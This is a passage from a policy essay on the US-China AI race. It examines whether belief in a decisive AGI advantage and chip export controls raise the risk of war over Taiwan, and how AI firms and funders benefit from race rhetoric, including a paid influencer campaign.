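Triolo's most serious charge concerns *decisive strategic advantage*, the belief discussed earlier that the first country to reach AGI could dominate all others. Like Brakel, he fears that this belief could lead one side to attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. He also describes a path to war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI using those chips, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered.

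Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect", in which each American restriction leads a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so the two governments could disagree about which is stronger, and both might enter a war expecting to win.

China's retaliation so far has been economic. Triolo cites its restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, which can be documented, unlike a future attack on Taiwan. The effect of the controls is also hard to separate from that of the American lead. If Beijing feared American AGI enough to attack, it might do so even if Nvidia were free to sell to China. But the controls do add a specific danger, because China has less to lose from a war that would cut off its supply of Taiwanese-made chips if it already can't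 buy them.

The danger would shrink if both governments stopped believing in a decisive advantage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable products. In April 2026, Chinese models made up four of the six most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. In 2025, the favourite model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month. This is good evidence about today's market but weaker evidence about a laboratory whose models could improve themselves, which is what believers in a decisive advantage worry about.

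Control advocates can answer that withholding chips is milder than the alternatives, because it destroys nothing and Washington can reverse it. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Others have proposed sabotaging a rival's data centres.

This is a reasonable defence if controls replace harsher measures. But a government can restrict chips and also start a crash programme, and if Rhodium is right, the restrictions make such a programme more likely. The comparison also leaves out gentler options, such as the narrower controls that Hsu favours. The defence also depends on how well the controls work, and Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that they can't stop frontier AI from spreading. If so, they wouldn't justify even a small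 added risk of war.

### Who profits from talk of a race

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it wins them support from governments. The companies' own documents support this claim. Transformer found that OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times and use it to justify every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

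In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes three false promises: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, speeds up innovation, and improves national security. He disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He thinks the argument persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories.

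The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI also cited China when they pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI, and both won large contracts in the same period. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

Chip controls divide the industry much more than the other policies do:

| Policy justified by competition with China | Companies likely to gain | Companies likely to lose |
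|---|---|---|
| Lighter regulation of AI | American AI developers | Few |
| More military spending on AI | Palantir, Scale AI | Few |
| Chip controls | American AI developers, Huawei | Nvidia, AMD, makers of chipmaking tools |

Nvidia calls the controls "misguided", and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted tightening them. Triolo himself puts the cost to the chip industry in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If think tanks that support controls are serving industry, they are helping one part of it and hurting another. Anthropic is the most plausible beneficiary, since the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. That gives it a motive to support them, but its support alone doesn't show whether it is sincere.

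Funding ties also complicate the critics' position. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, yet its article criticises CSET and RAND, which share that funder.

The writer Scott Alexander turns the charge of inconsistency on people who oppose safety rules because of China but support selling it chips, arguing that they have their priorities backwards. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises his argument as saying that safety rules add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model, while export policy could change the American advantage in compute from 30-fold to 1.7-fold. By the lag formula used earlier, a 2% loss of compute would shorten the American lead by less than five days, while the change in export policy would cut it from about 25 months to four. Rules that make companies wait would shorten the lead by more than a 2% loss of compute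 would, but the comparison still counts against those who mention China only when regulation comes up.

The charge of serving AI developers best fits people like Feith, who want strict export controls and light regulation at home, because both policies help developers. It fits the heads of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI poorly, because they campaign for safeguards as well as export controls.

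#### The paid influencers

The best-documented case of undisclosed funding for warnings about China comes from a 2026 WIRED investigation by Taylor Lorenz. In April a marketing agency called SM4 offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI, according to *The Influence Machine*, which recounts her findings. The agency wanted influencers with left-leaning audiences. Sample scripts warned that China was stealing American jobs, and one ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" Viewers would not have learned who was paying. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the campaign encouraged influencers to mention data privacy and national security.

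The instructions came from Build American AI, a nonprofit funded by Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched the fund in 2025, and it has raised more than $140 million in contributions and pledges. Build American AI had about $50 million in cash at the end of August 2026, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

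No think tank is known to be part of this chain, and the campaign's sponsors have priorities other than chip controls. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes Build American AI's main aim as replacing state AI laws with federal regulation. The investigation is therefore strong evidence that people in the AI industry pay to spread fear of China, but it provides almost no evidence about Hudson, CSET or RAND. As a nonprofit, Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, so the public can't tell who funded any particular video.
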